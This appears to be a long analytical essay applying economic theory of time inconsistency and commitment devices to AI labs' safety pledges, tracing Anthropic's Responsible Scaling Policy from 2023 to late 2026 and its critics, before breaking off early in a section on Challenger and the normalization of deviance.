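# Time inconsistency and commitment devices for AI labs: whether self-imposed safety conditions can hold

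## What time inconsistency is, and what a promise needs in order to hold

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called labs, have publicly promised to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, published a primer on these promises, which it called "if-then commitments". If a model has some dangerous capability, the lab will delay releasing it, or even developing it further, until certain safeguards are in place. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a frontier safety policy, a document that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write something similar.

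An AI lab can easily promise to delay a dangerous model before that model exists. By the time it does exist, the lab has paid for it, customers want it, and a rival may be selling something comparable. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best for someone on the day they make it but no longer best for them when the time comes to carry it out. The usual answer is a commitment device, an arrangement that a party sets up in advance to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Whether an AI lab can build one that works is an open question, but economists have studied the general problem since the 1950s.

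### The flood plain and the inflation promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people do build there, though, dams and levees become worth their cost. The government announces that it will never build them, but people can foresee that it will want to once families live on the plain. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Only a law against building houses there would have prevented this.

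The government in this story has not lied about what it wants. Policymakers will behave this way if, at each date, they choose whatever is best from that point on. Kydland and Prescott noted that such policymakers need not be stupid or wicked. They need not be short-sighted either.

Their other main example was inflation, and here one can put numbers on the damage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to the pair's Nobel prize, has a compact version. Unemployment depends on whether inflation takes people by surprise:

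u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u* the rate at which it settles when nobody is surprised, π actual inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they signed their wage contracts, and α the strength of the effect. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire. The government dislikes inflation and would also like unemployment to be somewhat below u*, at ku*, where k is less than 1. It wants to keep this loss small:

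½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ²

The weight γ measures how much the government minds inflation. Suppose u* is 5%, the government's target for unemployment is 3% (so k is 0.6), α is 1 and γ is 0.5. The government promises zero inflation. If everyone believes the promise and the government keeps it, the loss is 2. But once the wage contracts are signed, inflation of about 1.3% would bring unemployment down to 3.7% and cut the loss to 0.67, so the government inflates. Wage-setters can work this out too, so they stop believing the promise. The only inflation rate that the government will choose when people expect it is α(1 − k)u*/γ, which is 4% here. Unemployment is still 5% and the loss is 6, three times what it would be if the government could not break its promise.

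The classic remedy is to delegate the decision. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a government can do better by giving monetary policy to an independent central bank run by someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation a weight γ of 1, instead of the public's 0.5, delivers 2% inflation and reduces the loss from 6 to 3, measured with the public's weight. A banker who cared only about inflation would reduce the loss further in the example, but real economies suffer shocks, and that banker would do nothing about them. From the early 1990s, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and others gave their central banks more independence, and the Academy reported evidence that such reforms lower inflation without raising average unemployment.

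Delegation works because the person making the decision has different preferences from the government, and the government cannot easily overrule them. A parliament can still take away a central bank's independence, but only slowly and in public. Kydland and Prescott had similarly argued that rules should be slow to change and simple enough that deviations are obvious. They suggested that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

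An AI lab resembles the government on the flood plain in that other people act on its promise before the lab has to keep it. An engineer chooses an employer, a customer signs a contract, or a legislator decides that a bill can wait. By then the lab has received most of the benefit it will get from the promise, and only the burden of keeping it remains. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the public knows. In Kydland and Prescott's models, the public recognizes a promise that the government will not want to keep. Nobody outside a lab knows its incentives that well, so people may trust a weak promise for quite a while.

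### Three reasons for breaking a promise

A lab that promised to wait may go ahead because waiting now has greater disadvantages, even though its goals are the same. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency problem as one of this kind, arising from the constraints that the decision-maker faces.

Or its preferences may have changed. The standard treatment is Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which studies a person dividing consumption over time. Suppose someone gives full weight to this year, half weight to next year and a weight of 0.45 to the year after. A tedious job next year would take 6 units of effort and bring 8 units of benefit the year after that. Today the job is worth −3 + 3.6 = 0.6, so the person plans to do it. A year later the effort gets full weight and the benefit only half, so the job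 is worth −6 + 4 = −2 and the person drops the plan. The person has learned nothing new and still discounts in the same way, but now weighs the job from a year later. Strotz proved that only someone who discounts the future at a constant rate avoids this. A company's preferences can also change more simply, because managers leave and new investors arrive.

The remaining possibility is that the lab learned something, for example that the capability it feared is harmless or that the safeguard it promised to wait for is useless. This is a good reason to drop the promise, because keeping it would no longer serve its purpose.

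Some people argue that a change in incentives can also be a good reason to break a promise. If a careless rival is about to pull ahead, a careful lab that stops may leave the world in more danger. That could be right, but a lab can foresee the possibility of a rival when it makes the promise. If it wants to be released in that event, it can write an escape clause, and others can discount the promise accordingly. A lab that claims the exception only after the rival appears has given others no chance to do that, even if its reasoning is sound.

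Outsiders hear the same explanation whichever of the three reasons applies. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that a party retreating from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that even the other side finds persuasive. "We have learned more since then" is an effective excuse, and sometimes it is true. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, poses the problem to his graduate students through the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks. When he begs to be released, how do the shipmates know whether to trust his plea or his earlier order? Ulysses had at least told his crew in advance what to do if he begged. People watching an AI lab usually have no such instructions, and the managers who explain the change know far more about the models than their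 audience does. It would help if the lab had said beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

### Tying one's own hands

Strotz saw two strategies for people who know they will not follow their own plans. One is to make only plans they will follow. For a lab, that means promising less, which is honest but does not help anyone who needed the larger promise. The other is to precommit, either by removing the later option or by arranging a penalty for one's future self. His examples were insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often, and his answer was uncertainty. People who do not know what they will want, or what opportunities will arise, will give something up to keep their options open. Few industries are as uncertain as AI,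 so labs have a strong reason to avoid binding themselves.

The social theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses tied to the mast as his model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay. The later book's opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists ways people bind themselves. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing it exists.

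Elster came to doubt that self-binding is common in politics. He credits the change to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Something similar may hold for AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, one benefit of voluntary if-then commitments is that they are a trial run for regulation, which would also bind a lab's competitors. That is a legitimate aim, but a lab that values its promise mainly as a way to bring others along loses much of its reason to keep it if they don't follow.

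Schelling's example of a house sale shows how a penalty can make a promise credible. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply saying that $16,000 is his limit won't convince the seller, so he makes a public and enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than that, or lose $5,000. With the lost bet included, any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The $5,000 is a forfeit, which is money or property that someone loses by breaking a promise. If the person making the promise hands over the forfeit in advance, it is called a bond. The bet works because it changes the buyer's situation, even if he is no more sincere than before.

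*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) extended the idea from haggling to lasting business relationships, in which each side has invested in assets that are of little use elsewhere. The partners can offer each other what Williamson called hostages, things of value that the giver stands to lose by walking away. A hostage makes cheating less attractive and can also compensate the injured partner. A firm that expected to cheat would be reluctant to offer one, so the offer is also evidence of the giver's intentions.

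### Why a promise its maker can rewrite is weak

Ulysses stays bound because his crew control the ropes. Strotz took his epigraph from the passage in which Ulysses orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A frontier safety policy has nobody in the crew's role. The company writes it, interprets it and can publish a new version, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its 2023 pledge to pause. A lab in this position never has to break a promise, because it can amend the promise first. Most company policies leave the companies that write them freer than the kings of Persia were, according to a passage from Spinoza in the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound*. Their subjects worshipped these kings as gods, but the kings could not repeal an established law.

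A promise is stronger when somebody else has the power to release you from it, but it matters who. Schelling saw a flaw in his own example. The seller can offer the man who took the bet a modest sum to call it off, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. He will probably accept. This is renegotiation, a change to a promise by those who have power over it, and it is always a danger when they are not the people whom the promise protects. If a lab promises an investor that it will put safety first, the two of them can later agree on something else without the public having a say. Schelling suggested that the buyer could bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much, or with an institution whose whole business depends on never renegotiating.

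People do not write promises so complete that they never need amending. Oliver Hart and John Moore, who developed the theory of incomplete contracts from the late 1980s, explained why. The parties cannot list every contingency, and even when they foresee one, they may be unable to describe it precisely enough for a court to check later whether it has occurred. Real contracts therefore have gaps, which the parties fill by bargaining afterwards.

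This problem is severe for AI promises. The conclusive test of whether a model can guide a novice to a working weapon would be to let novices try. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, that would mean producing and releasing dangerous weapons. Evaluators therefore use stand-ins, such as questions on chemistry and biology, or laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute. Whether a model has crossed the line is then a matter of judgement, usually the lab's.

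A blunter rule would leave less to judge. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, describes "no flood relief, period" as one sort of rule. A plan that prescribes different responses to different circumstances is also a rule, so long as it constrains the policymaker in advance. Kydland and Prescott leaned towards simple rules, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that a simple rule that ignores circumstances can do worse than no rule when something unforeseen happens. If-then commitments are conditional rules, and each condition can be disputed. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. With that "or", carrying on and testing more carefully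 can count as keeping the promise.

Schelling was writing about threats, but his reasoning also applies to promises. Any loophole the other side can see weakens a commitment, and if nobody has defined the limits objectively, both sides will find reasons to avoid the unpleasant consequence when it comes due. He also doubted that a commitment should depend on one critical point. A series of small penalties for small steps is more believable than one enormous penalty at the end, because the penalties are early and small enough that people can see them applied. If a lab has never delayed a release by a week, people have little evidence that it would delay one by a year.

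### When a lab keeps its word

These pieces fit into one rough condition. When the moment comes, a lab will keep its promise if

S + R + qF ≥ C

C is the revenue and competitive position the lab loses by keeping the promise. S is the value the lab itself places on the resulting gain in safety. That gain is worth more than S to everyone else, which is why outsiders want a promise. If S alone were greater than C, the lab would wait without a promise.

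R is the reputation that the lab would lose by breaking its word. In the 1980s, Robert Barro, David Gordon and others used the theory of repeated games to show that a government with full discretion may, under some conditions, keep inflation low just to protect its reputation. But Schelling argued that a pledge is worthless unless people know both what the party pledged and what it then did.

F is the forfeit and q is the chance that someone enforces it. A risk-neutral lab would treat a $1 billion forfeit with a 50% chance of enforcement as equivalent to a certain loss of $500 million. If whoever holds the forfeit would settle for less, F is that lower amount.

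C is the term most likely to grow rapidly. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. Suppose, with assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, that a six-month delay loses a fifth of that half-year's revenue. At the start of 2025 the half-year is worth $0.5 billion, so C is $0.1 billion. In May 2026 the half-year is worth $23.5 billion, so C is $4.7 billion. Suppose also that the company had put up a $0.5 billion forfeit that was certain to be enforced, and ignore S and R. At first the forfeit is five times what the company would gain by breaking its promise. Sixteen months later it is about a tenth. The forfeit stops binding when the run rate passes $5 billion, or $2.5 billion if the chance of enforcement is only 50%.

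The fifth is a guess, and revenue is not profit, so the true C could be much smaller. It could also be larger, since a customer who leaves during a delay may not come back. In either case, the forfeit stays fixed while the business grows. A forfeit set at a tenth of the current run rate would have grown with the business, but the lab would have to agree to it early, while it still had something to gain from being believed.

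R and S may grow as well, which is the best reason not to treat the erosion as a law. A company with $47 billion of revenue has more customers to lose. Suppose that breaking the promise would drive away 15% of the half-year's revenue. Then R is about $3.5 billion in May 2026, and with the old forfeit still in place, S needs to be only about $0.7 billion for the promise to hold. If a breach would drive away a fifth or more, the promise holds without a forfeit, however large the company grows. S could rise too, because a more capable model can do more damage, some of it to the lab that built it. Whether the promise survives growth therefore depends largely on whether customers, staff and governments punish a lab that breaks its word.

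### Four questions for any promise

Whether a promise holds depends partly on who can change it. If the lab alone can change it on any day it chooses, how much it would forfeit by breaking the promise hardly matters. A change that needs outside consent, or that takes effect only after a long delay, as in Kydland and Prescott's two-year proposal, at least gives other people time to object.

A promise needs someone who can enforce it. Schelling remarked that the law gives corporations the "right" to be sued. This right lets a company make promises, because without it nobody would lend to the company or sign a contract with it. A claimant also needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. If nobody has standing, q is zero.

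Whether a promise holds depends partly on what the lab would lose by breaking it, compared with what it would gain. Both should be measured on the day of the breach, and both can be far from what anyone expected when the lab made the promise.

For a promise to hold, others must also be able to see when it is broken. Some promises can't be checked from outside, and for these Schelling advised tying the bargain to something visible, even if it is not quite what one cares about. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot tell how the voter voted, and so does better to pay only if the candidate wins. An AI lab that promises "adequate" safeguards has promised something only its own staff can assess. If it instead promises not to sell a model before an outside tester has signed a report, anyone can check the dates.

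## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not yet make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a much narrower one. Every version is still online, so anyone can see how the promise changed and what reasons Anthropic gave.

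### What the 2023 policy required

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks testing whether it could keep itself running without human help.

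Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could release the model, expert testers had to try and fail to get it to help cause a catastrophe. If tests halfway through a training run showed that a model was about to reach ASL-3, and the security work needed another four months, Anthropic would stop the run for four months. If only the protections against misuse were missing, it could finish training but not release the model. The company's general rule was to pause or delay "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

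Anthropic expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It did not specify safeguards for ASL-4 and above, because nobody had built such models, but it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

To avoid a race to the bottom, a footnote in the 2023 policy barred Anthropic from treating its own models as less risky because another company already sold similar ones. The policy described one emergency in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state were scaling recklessly towards a global catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments first.

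Anthropic could also rewrite the whole RSP. It announced in 2023 that its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board. The board did not need the trust's consent. The procedure is much the same today, and a new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the RSP, and the company had staked nothing that it would lose by breaking it.

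Even so, Anthropic told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the RSP's most notable aspect. In the same submission, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

### Smaller amendments, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic amended the policy three times before the 2026 rewrite and kept the central promise each time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contains the same sentence.

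The details around the pledge changed a good deal. In version 2.0, a model that could keep itself running triggered more tests instead of automatically triggering ASL-3, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The company also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. On its page of RSP updates (2026), Anthropic admits that it finished the last round under the old rule three days late, and says a longer interval would prevent rushed work.

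In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, so it had dropped the duty to define ASL-4 shortly before that duty would have applied. Version 2.2, released the same month, removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each amendment, and some of the reasons were good, but a series of such changes can loosen the rules a long way while the main promise remains in the text.

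By then the policy also had a milder footnote about rivals. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its model would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act. This escape clause was vague, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether a rival had triggered it and how far to lower its requirements.

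### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It includes a two-column table of safeguards, with one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and the other for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The two columns differ most clearly on models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons worse than any in the past. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such a team could not steal the model or trick it into helping. Anthropic thinks this would probably require the fourth of five security levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. In its own column, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying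 threats. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not have gone ahead without safeguards strong enough to keep the risk acceptable. It now recommends such safeguards to all developers and says it cannot commit to adopting them alone.

An appendix about competitors still includes a promise to delay. The promise applies if Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

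This clause is narrower than it looks. "Highly capable" currently means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make weapons would not trigger the clause. The clause also requires clear evidence that no rival is close, so uncertainty about rivals releases Anthropic. The promise lapses once a competitor seems likely to develop a comparable model. The Indian Express put this point later, reporting in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company would not hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

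The appendix also covers the opposite case. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Suppose there are five such competitors, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting the evidence about each, independently of the others. It would then have evidence about all five only about a third of the time. A single secretive or careless competitor is enough to release every company that adopts such a clause from its commitment.

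Version 3.0 also added a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. The trust therefore has more say over such a decision than over an amendment to the RSP, which requires only that it be consulted. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a researcher would need to judge the risk.

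Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company says the goals are not hard commitments and that it will publicly grade itself on them.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main argument in version 3.0 is that pausing is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

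The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for four. The first dangerous model then arrives four months later, and the careful developer is still ahead. If its lead is only one month, the same pause delays the first dangerous model by one month, and a rival builds it. A pause is most useful when it is no longer than the lead, so a clause tied to the lead makes some sense.

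The argument also has a flaw that the 2023 footnote was written to guard against. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would leave four on the market and barely reduce the risk, so none withdraws. To address this, Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to admit when the total risk is high, which informs the public but does not take any model off the market.

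In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected capability thresholds to bring about agreement. When a model reached one, the company would apply safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. Only some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish such frameworks. But the US federal government moved slowly and came to care more about competitiveness.

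Anthropic also found it harder than expected to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking everyone else to do the same.

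Finally, the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

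Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on if-then commitments, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also complained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Staff had a motive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had might oblige the company to provide safeguards it could not build in time. This is a serious objection to any if-then commitment in which the promisor also runs the tests. It can also be read as a reason to give the tests to someone else, but version 3.0 still leaves most of the judgement with Anthropic.

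### The critics, and Karnofsky's replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as something firmer. By his account, employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast. He had been complaining that Anthropic had broken an informal promise not to push AI capabilities forward. The employees disputed that promise and told him to hold the company to the RSP, which was the explicit commitment.

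Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that. But he denied that he had ever promised a unilateral pause himself. His writing had always presented if-then commitments as a route to regulation. The 2024 primer had also suggested escape clauses, including one that would let a company stop adhering to its commitments if someone without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

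Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but he objected to what other employees had said and to the policy itself, which could have stated plainly that it depended on other companies if that was the intention. Habryka somewhat overstated how unconditional the policy was, since it had footnotes about emergencies and rivals. But readers will not expect a footnote to undo a public commitment, made on the opening page, not to train dangerous models.

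Others complained that people had relied on the promise, and one commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but he was surprised that people had offered so few specific examples of who had promised what and who had changed plans as a result. He answered the complaint that this was no ordinary revision by saying that people should expect a new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed that only the details could change.

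That reply is hard to reconcile with the word "commitment". When a defender of the old policy argued that it had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, Habryka answered that it had left out the most important condition, which was whether the leadership still thought pausing was a good idea, and that if they did not, they could change the policy.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that Anthropic had broken important promises, making it harder to trust the company in future and harder for labs and governments to trust each other. But in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave the company credit for saying so in advance. Two days later, in a second post on the policy, he called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company could change the contents at any time.

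*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sided with Anthropic, arguing that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. It also raised the concern that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

The criticism continued into October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as filtering biology questions strictly and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these were sacrifices. Customers seem to have minded the change less. The company's revenue run rate had passed $47 billion by May, three months after the rewrite. Revenue might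 have grown even faster without the change, but there is little sign here of the reputational damage that could make a company keep its promises.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

A lab may abandon a promise because keeping it now means giving up more, because its preferences have changed, or because it has learned that the promise no longer serves its purpose. Some evidence supports each explanation in Anthropic's case.

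Anthropic learned in 2024 that one of its triggers was set too low, and later that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it did not learn that the danger was smaller than it had feared, and it had become less confident that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nor had it found the safeguards useless. By its own account, the RSP had spurred it to build better ones, and the ASL-3 measures had proved feasible.

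Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had recognized from the beginning that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time they were needed. The lack of help was new information, but it made the pledge harder to keep without showing that a pause would be pointless. If Anthropic foresaw the problem in 2023, it could have made the pledge conditional on government help then.

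Rising cost therefore explains most of the change, but Anthropic changed the policy before it had to bear that cost. Version 3.0 describes a world in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, and adds that this "has not yet arisen". The timing is uncomfortable for the company because on 10 February 2026, two weeks before releasing the rewrite, it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic was open about wanting to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Changing early was more honest than waiting to be caught, but it also meant that nobody saw whether the promise would hold.

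The escape clause already in version 2.2 of the policy might have been enough. It let Anthropic continue only if it could point to a rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without safeguards. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic continue unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close. The rewrite mainly reversed the burden of proof, and neither slow regulation nor unclear tests required that.

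The evidence on preferences is thinner. Mowshowitz noted that Karnofsky, who led the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. One commenter pointed out that Amodei would become very rich when the company listed its shares, and so would Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, its president. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since about early 2025, when the run rate was roughly $1 billion, which weakens the simplest explanation based on money, although he could have seen the growth coming. Outsiders cannot tell how much any of this mattered.

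### What Anthropic has done under the new policy

Anthropic amended the policy four more times in under five months, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Some of the changes made it stricter. Version 3.2 let the LTBT request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any lab can do without a policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

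The Roadmap has a longer record. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) includes a dated log of changes, which by 19 October looked like this:

| Goal | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Start "moonshot" security projects | Started two by 2 April. On 5 May it moved the deadline for their first phase from 15 May to 30 September, and on 19 October it judged the work broadly complete |
| Report on how long to keep user data for safety purposes | Finished it on 29 March, then decided against a follow-up goal |
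| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Declared this met on 8 July |
| Build automated testing that finds more weaknesses than outside testers do | Finished in October, ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027 |
| Check that models follow Claude's constitution, the document on how they should behave | Reworded one part in July and retired the goal in October |
| Keep central records of AI development and monitor them | Still open, due 1 January 2027 |
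| Make broad security improvements | Added datacentre and platform security in October; due 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic had promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not meet it. The postponement in May does not look like a breach of that promise, since the company moved the effort to other security work it thought more valuable. The testing goal is the clearest success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it when it set the goal in February. The company's automated system then equalled or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where the outside testers had taken weeks or months.

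The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had begun checking samples of its training data against the constitution, and stopped doing so routinely when the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. The company has promised to publish more of its thinking. The Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, which means ensuring that models do not cause harm of their own accord. Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own results, but the log is detailed enough for outsiders to dispute the grades, and the 2023 policy never produced such a record.

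In November 2026 Anthropic reached its threshold for AI research, which it had spent two years redefining. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 5 November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a report on where the company stood against the RSP. Anthropic had warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met it.

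*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on how its current models had performed. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

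Shortly before the shares began trading, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's Swedish news brief *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Given the change to the prospectus, this was almost certainly the part on automated AI research.

Activating this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Version 3.0 lists the company's own measures for it as ambitious security projects, close monitoring of all internal AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, strong testing of its safeguards, and Risk Reports with an outside reviewer. Anthropic had finished some of these by November, but the monitoring was not due until January. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready.

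The significant-lead clause could still require a delay, since the same measure of AI progress defines a "highly capable" model. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur reported Amodei's estimate in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and also reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice.

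## Challenger and the gradual loosening of safety thresholds

Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its pledge to pause, so critics could compare the old and new texts and argue about the reasons. A safety rule can also weaken without any announcement. An organisation makes an exception, nothing bad happens, and the next exception takes the last one as its starting point. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its safety rules as acceptable. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

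### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a main ring that was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight.

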